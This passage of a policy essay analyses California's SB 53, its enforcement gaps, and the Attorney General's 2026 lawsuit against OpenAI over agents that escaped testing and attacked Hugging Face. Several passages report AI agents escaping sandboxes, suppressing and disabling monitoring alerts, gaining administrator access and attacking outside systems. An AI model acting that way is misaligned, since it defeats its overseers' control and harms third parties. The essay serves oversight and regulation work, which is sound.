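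Invited evaluators also have trouble finding out what happens after they leave. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found some. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected the system in actual use, but METR hasn't verified this, according to Bot Mutiny. An authority using the enforcement pyramid would need that verification to know whether persuasion had worked.

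### SB 53 and the three rights of tripartism

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a public interest group to see what the regulator sees, sit in on the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and be able to sue. The table compares their proposal with what SB 53 gives a watchdog and what METR obtained from Anthropic by agreement.

| Right | A watchdog under SB 53 | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| **Information** | Frameworks and transparency reports, with possible redactions; anonymized annual summaries from 2027 | Extensive internal data, but Anthropic could refuse requests and redact what METR published |
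| **A seat at the table** | None | Discussions with staff, on topics that Anthropic had agreed to |
| **Power to sue** | None; only the Attorney General can seek penalties | None |

SB 53 does most for the right to information, because it requires developers to publish documents they used to publish voluntarily. The Midas Project could make its September case only because OpenAI had to publish a framework. But watchdogs can't read the confidential summaries of risks from internal use that large developers send to Cal OES. If the Midas Project could have read OpenAI's summaries, it might have learned whether the company had assessed loss of control at all.

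A watchdog with the same access as Cal OES, the state office that receives developers' reports, would still have less access than METR had. Cal OES receives only summaries, while METR, a private group, questioned a frontier developer's researchers and worked with internal measurements, with the company's permission.

Under SB 53, the state neither negotiates nor approves a developer's framework, so outside groups have no such process to join. Developers also decide whether to invite outside assessors and whom to choose. In the February dispute, a group that had reviewed OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in advance could have asked whether high cybersecurity risk alone triggered the safeguards. OpenAI could then have answered before it had a finished model waiting for release.

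A right to sue would have changed both disputes more. The Midas Project could have asked a judge to decide what the February clause meant. It could also have demanded the expert judgments on autonomy that OpenAI cited, because each side must hand over relevant documents before trial. Without that right, the group could only try to persuade the Attorney General, whose office wouldn't say whether it was looking into the first complaint.

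A serious argument against letting outside groups sue is that developers, who write their own rules, could respond by promising less. They would have reason to, because the penalty can reach $1 million per violation and a zealous group might sue over every missing label, including those that hide no danger. A factory sued over sulphur limits can't rewrite the limits. A right to sue would therefore work better alongside some minimum standard for what a framework must contain.

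Inside access can't substitute for these rights, partly because the company chooses its evaluator. In tripartism, a representative who goes easy on a firm risks losing the position to a tougher rival. An evaluator chosen by the firm has the opposite incentive, since it may be replaced if it is too tough. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access.

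That hasn't happened at Anthropic so far. METR published a critical review in May, and in August the company gave METR far more data than before. But Anthropic has the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, so its readiness to accept criticism is a poor guide to how a company with worse practices would treat an evaluator.

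## What the Attorney General can do with a signal

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 but couldn't take the company to court. The law's only formal response to a breach is a lawsuit for financial penalties, which only the Attorney General can bring.

### What a violation costs

A large frontier developer may have to pay a civil penalty if it:

- fails to publish or submit a document that the law requires
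- makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its own framework
- fails to report a critical safety incident
- fails to comply with its framework

The civil penalty depends on how severe the violation was, up to $1 million for each one. An earlier version of the bill would have allowed up to $10 million. Retaliation against a whistleblower isn't on the list of violations that carry this penalty, so the only civil penalty for it is the much smaller one in the Labor Code.

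The maximum penalty, $1 million, is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as a large frontier developer, with $500 million a year. It is a smaller share for any larger company.

The total could be higher if a court finds several violations, but SB 53 doesn't explain how to count them. Forlini reported that the Midas Project counted at least three in its September allegation, because OpenAI had made three releases without the risk tiers it had promised. Three violations would make the maximum $3 million, or $12 million if each of the 12 missing tiers is a separate violation. Fortune (2026) wrote that the group's first allegation, about GPT-5.3-Codex, could expose OpenAI to "millions of dollars in fines", but that assumes a court would find more than one violation in the release of a single model.

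There is a case for modest penalties. According to *Trust but Verify*, SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks that can inform later policies. Enormous fines might also lead developers to promise and disclose less. But the state gets the evidence only if developers follow the disclosure rules, and a small penalty gives them less reason to comply.

### The missing steps on the pyramid

SB 53 provides one step of the enforcement pyramid, the civil penalty. The table shows what officials would have to find elsewhere.

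| Step | Under SB 53 | Under other California law |
|---|---|---|
| **Persuasion** | No formal process, but officials can talk to a developer | The same |
| **Warning** | No formal notice or deadline to correct a breach | The Attorney General can send a cease-and-desist letter |
| **Civil penalty** | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation of the Unfair Competition Law |
| **Order to change practices** | No express power | A court can issue an injunction |
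| **Halting a model** | No express power | An injunction might do this |
| **Criminal penalty** | None | Only if the conduct is a crime under another law |
| **Loss of licence** | None, because developers don't need a licence | None |

The lack of a provision for warnings is the least important gap, because an Attorney General can warn a company without special permission. In January 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter over sexualized images that people had made with its Grok model. That letter relied on other laws, but he could write a similar one about a missing risk tier.

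The lack of stronger sanctions is a more serious gap. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that an agency whose only sanction is drastic will rarely dare to use it. SB 53 has the opposite problem, because if a rich developer pays the penalty and carries on as before, the Attorney General can only seek another penalty with the same maximum under SB 53. New York's version at least raises the maximum from $1 million to $3 million for repeat violations.

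SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed, had stronger sanctions. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum penalty would have been at least $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat. It would also have let the Attorney General ask for an injunction. Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills and thinks Newsom should have signed SB 1047, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

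The European Commission can use more of the enforcement pyramid than California's Attorney General can. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and require the developer to restrict or withdraw the model. No single California statute provides an equivalent sequence, so the Attorney General has to assemble one from older laws.

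Those older laws might also let others sue. District attorneys, some city attorneys and anyone who has lost money or property because of a violation can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, and they can base a claim on a breach of almost any other statute. A company like Hugging Face, which had to pay to clean up after an attack, might therefore try to sue a developer for breaking SB 53. But the Legislature reserved SB 53's penalties for the Attorney General, and no court has decided whether others can enforce its duties through the Unfair Competition Law. Even if they can, a private plaintiff could win an injunction and the return of lost money, but no penalty.

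### How much a developer should expect to pay

A developer that is deciding whether to break a rule won't assume that it will pay the maximum. It will also consider how likely it is to pay anything. The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that people weigh punishment in this way, and a simple version for SB 53 looks like this:

**Expected penalty = chance of a signal × chance that it reaches an authority with power × chance of successful action × penalty**

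Suppose that half of all breaches produce a signal, that half of those signals reach the Attorney General, and that the office wins a $1 million penalty in a fifth of those cases. The three fractions are invented, because nobody has the data to estimate them. The expected penalty per breach is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $1 million, or $50,000, which is less than an hour's revenue for a company at the revenue threshold.

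Suppose this company has promised to test each model for two weeks before release. It takes in about $19 million in two weeks, and most of that would come from existing products even if it ran the test. But if skipping the test raised that revenue by only 1 percent, the company would gain about $190,000, nearly four times the expected penalty.

The next table shows what happens to the expected penalty when California improves one part of the process after another.

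| Situation | Calculation | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $1 million | $50,000 |
| Every breach produces a signal | 1 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $1 million | $100,000 |
| Every signal also reaches the Attorney General | 1 × 1 × 0.2 × $1 million | $200,000 |
| The Attorney General also wins half the cases | 1 × 1 × 0.5 × $1 million | $500,000 |
| Starting point, but with a $10 million maximum | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × $10 million | $500,000 |

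With these numbers, perfect detection only doubles the expected penalty. Restoring the $10 million maximum would raise it as much as making detection and referral perfect and also winning more than twice as many cases. Even if every breach led to a penalty, the company would never pay more than $1 million per violation, so better whistleblower protection can't make up for a penalty that is too low.

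The same arithmetic shows why a developer might hide an incident. Suppose a developer broke its framework and caused an incident. If it reports the incident, the state is certain to get a signal, and the expected penalty for breaking the framework rises to $100,000. If it doesn't report, it commits a second violation, but each violation has an expected penalty of only $50,000. The total is $100,000 either way, so the penalties give the developer no financial reason to report.

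The model leaves out several things that companies care about, including legal fees, executives' time, and the chance that a lawsuit may drive away customers or lead to new laws. Many people at AI companies also want to follow the rules or prevent a disaster, whatever the penalty. The probabilities aren't independent either, since an employee who sends the Attorney General a detailed account makes both an investigation and a victory more likely. For a well-known company, bad publicity could easily outweigh a $1 million penalty, although that again depends on somebody finding out.

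### Madoff and the signal that led nowhere

The third number in the model, the chance of successful action, can be close to zero even when an excellent signal reaches the right agency. The SEC had such a signal about Bernard Madoff, a financier who ran the largest known Ponzi scheme, paying earlier investors with newer investors' money.

Harry Markopolos worked for a rival investment firm in Boston. Around 2000, his employer asked him to copy Madoff's strategy, which supposedly involved buying shares in large companies and using options to limit both gains and losses. Markopolos soon concluded that this strategy could not produce Madoff's results. The returns hardly ever dipped, even when share prices fell sharply, and a fund of Madoff's size would have needed more options than existed in the market. Like a watchdog comparing a developer's public documents, Markopolos was an outsider without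 access to internal records.

According to a 2009 report by the SEC's Inspector General, David Kotz, Markopolos sent his first memo to the SEC's Boston office in 2000, but it apparently never reached the New York office, which was responsible for Madoff. New York received a second memo in 2001 and decided within about a day not to pursue it. In 2005, Markopolos sent a much longer memo, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud". He listed about 30 warning signs and said a Ponzi scheme was highly likely. Boston took this memo seriously and made sure New York got it.

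The SEC's New York office opened an investigation. But its staff had little experience with Ponzi schemes, and they doubted Markopolos because he was neither an employee of Madoff's nor an investor. Some suspected he wanted a reward. They caught Madoff contradicting himself but still relied largely on what he told them. In May 2006, Madoff gave them his account number at the clearing house that keeps track of who owns American shares. He later told Kotz he had expected them to call the clearing house and discover the fraud, but nobody checked whether the shares were there.

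The SEC instead persuaded Madoff to register as an investment adviser, then closed the case in January 2008. He confessed that December, when the financial crisis led clients to try to withdraw more money than he had. Their account statements showed about $65 billion, nearly all of it fictitious.

The model's first two chances had risen to one by 2005, and the SEC could impose much heavier sanctions than SB 53 allows. The SEC failed because the people who received the signal didn't know how to test it and gave too much weight to who had sent it. California's Attorney General could make the same mistake with a complaint about an AI developer. The office has plenty of experience with deceptive advertising, but judging whether a model has long-range autonomy takes different skills.

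The SEC also had an advantage that California often lacks, because one call to a clearing house independent of Madoff would have settled the matter. No independent body keeps a record of the safety tests a developer has run, so investigators would have to get the evidence from the developer itself. This is easier when an outsider has its own evidence, as Hugging Face did.

### From the attack to the lawsuit

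Bonta's office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026, according to San Jose Inside's *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026). The office could investigate even though Cal OES thought the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, because the threshold limits only what developers must report.

At the end of the month, the office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information that Cal OES has no power to issue. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) adds that the office was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law.

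About seven weeks later, on November 16, Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. The suit came 118 days after OpenAI admitted its role in the attack, which is fast for a complicated technical case. OpenAI's public admission and detailed reports had already established much of what happened, so the state didn't have to prove from scratch that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

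### What the state alleges

In the press release *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), California Attorney General Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning that it thinks they are true but doesn't claim direct knowledge. No court has yet ruled on whether they are true.

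The first of the state's three main arguments in the California Attorney General's complaint is that OpenAI should have expected the attack. The company had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, knew that its models could behave destructively and deceptively, and removed their protections during experiments. In the weeks before the attack, it allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

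Public evidence, including OpenAI's own account of the warning signs its staff saw from May onwards, supports much of this. It's less clear that the attack was "entirely foreseeable", as Bonta puts it. One of the outside investigators, who knew the field well, titled her essay "The Hugging Face attack surprised me". But she hadn't seen those signs at the time, so her surprise is only a partial defence of the company.

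The state blames an internal culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. It will need evidence from inside the company to prove this, because neither OpenAI's technical report nor the outside investigation examined its managers' priorities.

The second part of the argument is that OpenAI deceived the public. It allegedly gave assurances that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while failing to follow its own internal policies. Bonta also cites the company's later disclosures. According to Boone, he pointed to OpenAI's report in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, OpenAI published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. These reports support the claim that the danger continues, but they don't show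 that the earlier assurances were false when OpenAI made them.

The third part concerns other incidents. The state alleges that OpenAI's agents also attacked or gained unauthorized access to:

- databases of code used by countless applications
- informational websites that the public relies on
- foreign government databases containing sensitive health information
- OpenAI's own infrastructure, where they obtained administrator access to critical systems

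The complaint also cites OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. At his press conference, Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The number is alarming, but its meaning depends on what OpenAI counted. One incident might be an agent briefly reaching a website it shouldn't have visited, or an attack by 700 agents. SB 53 doesn't settle what counts, because it doesn't define "loss of control".

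According to the complaint, OpenAI said it learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face had informed it of the attack. This simplifies OpenAI's own account, in which its staff had already found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files when Hugging Face confirmed the connection. Either way, OpenAI missed the attack while it was happening, which is the more important failure.

### The dispute over withheld information

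The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. It says the company refused to provide detailed information about "the full universe of incidents known to the company" and provided little in response to its subpoenas. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the alleged obstruction as repeated.

If the state's description is right, OpenAI gave the three researchers from METR and Redwood far more material than it gave the Attorney General, who has the power to penalize it. But companies often negotiate over subpoenas, and seven weeks is a short time to produce records from hundreds of experiments. OpenAI may also have had good reasons to redact security details.

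The state can use a lawsuit to gather evidence as well as to seek a sanction, which is useful when nobody has already sent it that evidence. In the lawsuit, it can demand documents and question OpenAI's employees under oath, and if OpenAI refuses, a judge can order it to comply.

The state investigated, issued a subpoena, called the answer inadequate and then sued, which fits the enforcement pyramid. It isn't publicly known whether Bonta first offered OpenAI a chance to settle, or what the company would have had to change.

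### Whether SB 53 is part of the case

The complaint's caption cites the Unfair Competition Law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Section 3494 allows public officials to act against a public nuisance, which is, roughly, something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of many people.

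The opening pages of the complaint, which outline the state's case, don't name SB 53 either. Boone, Barmann and Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, all describe claims of unfair competition or public nuisance, and none mentions one under SB 53.

SB 53 could still support a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, which makes a business practice "unlawful" if it breaks another law. A breach of SB 53 could help to prove that claim even if the caption doesn't mention SB 53. The allegation that OpenAI didn't follow its own policies would describe such a breach, provided those policies were in its framework. The allegation of misleading statements would too, provided they concerned catastrophic risk.

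But the size of the penalty suggests that SB 53 isn't an independent basis for the suit. Smalley reports that Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant that the court finds responsible, which is the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law. If he were suing directly under SB 53, he could ask for $1 million per violation.

The Attorney General had good reasons to choose the older laws over SB 53. Under SB 53, he would have had to prove that OpenAI broke a specific promise in its framework, or that the attack was a reportable incident despite what Cal OES had told the Legislature. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can argue that the way OpenAI ran its tests as a whole was unfair and that its assurances were misleading, without having to show a risk of 50 deaths. The older laws also let him ask for an injunction.

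Other states have used general laws against OpenAI too. According to Boone, at least eight had already sued over harm that they say ChatGPT caused its users, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. An official doesn't necessarily need a law about AI to act against an AI company, although it's harder for the company to know in advance what a general law requires.

### What the state wants from the court

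News reports differ on what relief Bonta is seeking. Boone writes that Bonta wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. According to Smalley, Bonta also wants the company to restore money that people and organizations lost. Barmann mentions monetary damages, but the complaint's title lists only abatement (getting rid of a nuisance), an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief", a category that doesn't normally include damages.

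The size of the penalties would depend on how the court counted violations. If it counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation and found both defendants responsible, they would owe at most $400,000 between them. If it instead counted a violation for each person who received a misleading statement, the total could be far larger. In a case about surgical mesh, a California judge counted about 275,000 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and a related advertising law, most of them in marketing materials, and ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $1,250 for each. An appeal court later reduced the total to $302 million.

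The claim that OpenAI misled the public may therefore matter more for the penalty than the cyberattack, but it could be hard to prove. Johnson & Johnson had described the risks of a medical product to doctors and patients who were deciding whether to use it, whereas relatively few people choose a chatbot because of what its developer says about its test environments.

The injunction is probably more important than the money. A judge could order OpenAI to keep its tests off the internet, monitor its agents continuously or stop a particular kind of experiment until it meets certain conditions. If OpenAI intentionally disobeyed such an order, it could owe up to $6,000 for each violation, with each day counting separately, and a judge could hold it in contempt. This would fill some of the gap near the top of SB 53's pyramid. But the state would first have to win its case or persuade the judge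 that the danger is too urgent to wait for a trial. The judge would also have to write technical rules for a field that changes every few months.

The nuisance claim is more uncertain. California has used public nuisance law successfully against companies whose products caused widespread harm. Ten cities and counties sued three companies over lead paint in old homes, and the companies eventually agreed to pay $305 million towards removing it. It was important to that case that the companies had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous, and Bonta similarly alleges that OpenAI knew about the danger. Courts elsewhere have been more sceptical. Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment in 2021 because it thought nuisance law shouldn't cover the sale of lawful products.

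OpenAI's case resembles a traditional nuisance, such as smoke from a factory, in that the alleged danger came from the company's activity on its own premises. But the state's case depends partly on attacks that haven't happened yet, while lead paint was already in hundreds of thousands of homes. The state's lawyers say that any product or service that uses a computer or an internet connection could be at risk in a future loss of control. A judge may want stronger evidence of who is in danger and how likely the harm is.

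### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the lawsuit singles out the company. He also said that it takes misalignment seriously and has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office. Smalley quotes the company as saying that, since the attack, it has published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified affected organizations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying and disclosing misaligned behaviour.

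OpenAI had announced some of the new safeguards in August, including more isolated sandboxes, restricted internet access, tighter control of model weights and much more computing power for monitoring its models' reasoning. If the safeguards work, they weaken the state's case for an injunction more than its case for penalties, because penalties concern what OpenAI did before adopting them.

The complaint about being singled out is partly fair. Anthropic, Meta and Google had also been involved in incidents in which models gained access to real systems, and California hasn't sued them. But no other known incident involved hundreds of agents attacking another company for days, and an Attorney General with limited staff has reason to start with the worst case. The choice to sue only one developer would be harder for Bonta to explain if similar evidence emerged about another and he did nothing.

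The lawsuit might also discourage other companies from disclosing incidents. OpenAI published detailed reports, and the state then used its disclosures in court. A developer that had an unreported escape in 2027 might see this and decide to say as little as possible. But the state is also suing over what OpenAI allegedly withheld, so silence may be safer only if no investigation begins.

### Which signals started the case

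*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state began investigating after the Hugging Face attack, so the earliest signals were public. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI announced that its models were responsible. In late August, just before the state announced its investigation, OpenAI and the outside investigators published reports with far more detail. The allegation about 80 losses of control came later, from OpenAI's admissions to the Attorney General.

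None of SB 53's channels visibly contributed to this. Cal OES had concluded that the attack wasn't reportable, so a mandatory incident report probably wasn't the source. The complaint's opening pages don't cite a whistleblower's report about OpenAI's tests. The Midas Project's two allegations concerned OpenAI's releases, not the escape of agents from a test.

A confidential report could have helped without anyone outside the government knowing. But if an insider had given the state a detailed account, it would probably have less reason to complain that it doesn't know the full extent of the incidents.

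So the state escalated because the victim detected the attack and the attacker's developer then admitted to it. Neither is likely in a typical breach of SB 53. If a developer quietly skips a promised test and nothing goes wrong, no victim has logs to publish, and the Attorney General has no obvious reason to issue a subpoena.

### The 2025 restructuring agreement

California had some influence over OpenAI that it doesn't have over other developers, because OpenAI began as a charity and the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, supervises charities. When the company wanted to restructure in 2025, it needed to avoid a legal challenge from Bonta, who agreed not to oppose the plan in return for a set of commitments.

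On questions of safety and security, the directors of the for-profit company must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation has a safety committee that can require the company to reduce risks and can stop it from releasing a model. OpenAI must also give the Attorney General advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The agreement gives the state more leverage because it covers matters that SB 53 leaves to developers and gives Bonta a reason to ask questions before anything goes wrong. But the power to stop a release belongs to the foundation's committee, not the state. That power alone wouldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came from an internal test rather than a release. The committee's power to require other safety measures would have been more relevant if its members had known about the warnings in May.

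Bonta doesn't appear to have relied on the agreement in the lawsuit. He named the foundation as a defendant, but the caption cites no law on charities, and the opening pages of the complaint don't mention the restructuring. He could still use the agreement in settlement talks, or argue separately that OpenAI broke its commitments. He wouldn't have that option against Anthropic, Google or Meta, which made no comparable agreement with the state.

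## Proposals to widen detection and connect it to enforcement

California was able to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack because the victim kept good logs and OpenAI then admitted its role. Reformers want the state to learn of future incidents without relying on such luck, and to be able to act on what it learns.

### Incidents outside the legal definition

SB 53 requires developers to report a theft of model weights or a loss of control only after it has killed or injured someone. Arnold and Llerena would drop that condition. They argue that if developers report only massive harm, governments will mostly learn what they would have heard anyway.

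The proposed reporting rules would also rely less on the terms "loss of control" and "deception", which are hard to define. Developers would still have to report either one, but they would also have to report other events likely to change what the government or the public understands about the risks. An event might qualify because nobody expected it, because it showed advanced abilities in a field such as biology or hacking, or because it exposed a failure of safety or security.

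The Hugging Face attack would easily meet this test, but smaller events are harder to judge. An Anthropic model exposed a weakness in the company's testing when it submitted visa applications to a real government website, but a developer could argue that a harmless mistake taught nobody anything important. The proposed test is therefore almost as open to dispute as SB 53's "materially increased catastrophic risk".

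Arnold and Llerena would deal with this by giving an agency narrow rulemaking power. The agency could publish examples of reportable events, add to them after each surprise, and remove those that everyone had come to understand. The Department of Technology can now recommend new definitions, but the Legislature has to adopt them. Developers might object that their duties would keep changing, although clear examples would spare them some guesswork.

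A wider definition could also overwhelm Cal OES, which has funding for only two positions to handle the reports. Arnold and Llerena would therefore keep most reports short and require demanding disclosures only for the worst incidents. If writing a report would interfere with stopping an attack, the developer could send a simple notice first and the details later. This would reduce the paperwork, but someone would still have to read the notices and identify the serious ones.

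### Regular reports on unreleased models

Developers often use their most capable models internally before anyone else can, sometimes with fewer safeguards. Arnold and Llerena want regular reports on unreleased models because they expect the gap between internal and public models to grow if companies use AI to speed up their own research.

SB 53 already requires large developers to send Cal OES summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, but this covers only the assessments they make. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company has to report only when it assesses a risk, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to assess less. A report with fixed questions would be due whether or not the company had assessed its risks. The questions might include which internal models are more capable than the public ones and whether any has got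 around its restrictions since the last report.

METR has argued that reporting on a schedule also saves time and removes the temptation to rush an assessment before a release. But scheduled reports can't replace prompt reports of individual incidents. About six weeks passed between the first warning signs at OpenAI and the attack on Hugging Face, so a quarterly report could have arrived too late.

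### OpenAI's requested amendments

Hugging Face's chief executive called on August 3, 2026 for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents. Eighteen days later, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. It made two requests:

- Developers should have to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation.
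- The law should require stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development, so that models can't get around a company's internal controls.

OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition covers the attack on Hugging Face but probably not agents' use of an unauthorized message board inside OpenAI, which was one of the earliest warning signs. A duty to monitor would help the state only if developers also had to report what they found.

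Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the changes could create a "moat" around OpenAI, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the extra staff and technology. He accepted that the protections could be necessary even if they helped OpenAI. A year earlier, OpenAI had made a similar argument to Newsom, warning that young companies often can't absorb the costs of compliance. Kimura's company specializes in systems for controlling AI, so it might gain from a monitoring requirement.

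The suspicion is reasonable, but it isn't a strong reason to reject the amendments. The Legislature could apply them only to large frontier developers, which can afford monitoring, though a model that can break into other companies' systems is no safer when a smaller company trains it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI mocked some of OpenAI's post but welcomed this part because policymakers are still surprised that a model can be dangerous before its release.

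The legislative session ended on August 31, ten days after OpenAI's post, and there is no sign that legislators adopted the changes in time. In November, *Trust but Verify* still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to achieve.

### Reports that say too little

SB 53 requires so little detail that even a prompt report can give the state almost no useful information. After the Hugging Face attack, Arnold and Llerena listed questions that such a report would leave open: how hard it was to escape the sandbox, how long OpenAI took to notice, whether anything similar had happened before, and when the company would restart its tests and with what safeguards.

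These proposals would let an agency set minimum contents for reports and give it investigative powers, because officials often don't know what to ask until after an incident. The Attorney General can already issue subpoenas, but a company that receives one has to treat the state as a likely opponent in court. An investigator at Cal OES could ask the same questions while persuasion was still possible.

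Cal OES would need more expertise to do this well. Arnold and Llerena suggest that outside auditors could establish the facts. METR and Redwood Research did something similar at OpenAI, but the company had to agree to their questions. An investigator with legal powers could have asked what managers knew about the earlier warnings.

Mandatory disclosure might also be fairer to companies that are already open. Arnold and Llerena note that under a mostly voluntary system, a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet.

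### Getting reports to someone who can act

Cal OES may share incident reports with other parts of government but doesn't have to. Arnold and Llerena argue that if reports stay in an agency with little authority, society bears most of the burden of reporting and gets few of the benefits. They want governors and legislatures to see more of the information, and the federal government to receive anything relevant to national security. They would also let officials warn companies that use software with the same vulnerabilities.

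Some of the information could come from abroad. The EU's AI Act allows European authorities to share confidential information with other countries under an agreement. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, so under such an agreement American officials could have received a report that California's law arguably didn't require.

A simpler rule might do more for enforcement. The Legislature could require Cal OES to send the Attorney General any report that suggests a breach of SB 53. Cal OES would then no longer have to decide whether a case deserved a lawsuit, which is a decision for lawyers.

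Leaks are a serious risk because an incident report may describe an unfixed flaw, and each additional recipient is another place from which someone could steal the report. Arnold and Llerena therefore want clear rules on confidentiality. Developers may also investigate less if they fear that their findings will reach a prosecutor. To reduce this fear, Arnold and Llerena would let companies combine reports and remove identifying details.

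Anonymous reports could show that escapes were becoming more common, but the Attorney General couldn't treat a company more strictly without knowing its name. American aviation addresses this problem by collecting reports of near misses confidentially and requiring operators to report accidents openly. California could do the same, as long as companies had to report attacks on another organization's computers openly, even when nobody was hurt.

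### What *Trust but Verify* recommends

Carnegie's November 2026 report, *Trust but Verify*, treats triage (sorting incident information by importance) as one of the early choices that will affect for years how California manages AI risk. An incident report that AI agents are still inside a hospital's network needs a same-day response, while one about a flaw the developer has already fixed may matter mainly as part of a pattern.

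On verification, the report recommends that California strengthen the organizations and methods it relies on to evaluate models and assess companies. It also recommends that the state prepare for recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and might improve very quickly. Policymakers face what the report calls an "evidence dilemma," because acting too early may lock in bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. The report proposes gathering evidence now and using it to write better laws later.

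This is a good argument for wider reporting, which costs little compared with most regulation and can be reversed, but a weaker one for leaving enforcement as it is. Evidence about how developers respond to penalties is also useful, and California won't get any if it never imposes them.

Three contributors to the report have since moved to organizations with a stake in its subject. Michael Chen is at Cal OES, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, a member of the advisory group, is at OpenAI. The report discloses these moves and states that all three finished their work on it beforehand. Its call for stronger verification doesn't obviously favour AI companies, but readers may want to consider the moves when reading its views on how far the state should trust those companies.

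### Insiders who stay silent

Contractors who test models have much less protection than employees. The Legislature could restore the broader wording from early drafts of SB 53, which covered contractors, and extend it to companies that provide evaluations. AI companies would probably raise the same concerns about trade secrets as in 2025.

The protection would also be hard to enforce. A developer rarely has to fire a contractor, because it can let the contract run out or withdraw access to its models. A useful law would have to treat both as possible retaliation, and the contractor would still have to show that the report contributed to the decision. Senator Grassley's federal bill would also protect contractors, but Congress hasn't passed it.

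California's AB 1405, signed in September 2026, bars registered AI auditors from punishing their own employees for certain kinds of whistleblowing, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditing firm itself may still lose the developer as a client over a disclosure.

The Legislature could easily raise the penalties for retaliation. If it added retaliation to the list of violations for which the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million, the maximum would be 100 times the current civil penalty. The state could also bring the case itself, so an employee who had just lost their income wouldn't have to sue the company alone. However, the Attorney General's lawyers might spend their time on ordinary disputes about dismissals.

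Rewards have the best evidence behind them, but they would work badly with SB 53's current penalties. A reward of 30 percent of the penalty would match the roughly $2 million that Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk at OpenAI only if the penalty were about $6.7 million, well above the maximum for a single violation. The state could raise the penalties or pay rewards from a separate fund.

A reward that depends on a successful penalty might also encourage an employee to wait until a breach was easy to prove. With AI, an early warning can be far more valuable than a complete report. The state could instead pay for any report that led to a useful correction, but officials would then have to put a value on harm that never happened.

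### Independent audits

Watchdogs can't see most of the evidence they need, but an outside auditor could examine it for them. Several measures from 2026 deal with such audits, though they differ greatly in whom they bind.

| Measure | Companies covered | Is an audit compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| **California's SB 813 and AB 1405** | AI auditors, and any company that chooses to hire one | No |
| **California's SB 1119** | Operators of companion chatbots | Yes, on child safety |
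| **Illinois's audit law** | Large frontier developers | Yes |
| **White House accord** | The six companies that signed it | Promised, but not legally required |

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9. The text of SB 813 reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) expressly leaves developers free not to hire an auditor, so they can train and release a frontier model in California without one. However, the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* gives the impression that companies must now undergo audits.

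SB 813 instead requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide, by January 1, 2028, how an auditor can qualify as an "independent verification organization" and how it can lose that status. The agency must consider whether the auditor has enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from the control of the company it audits. The company may pay the auditor at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.

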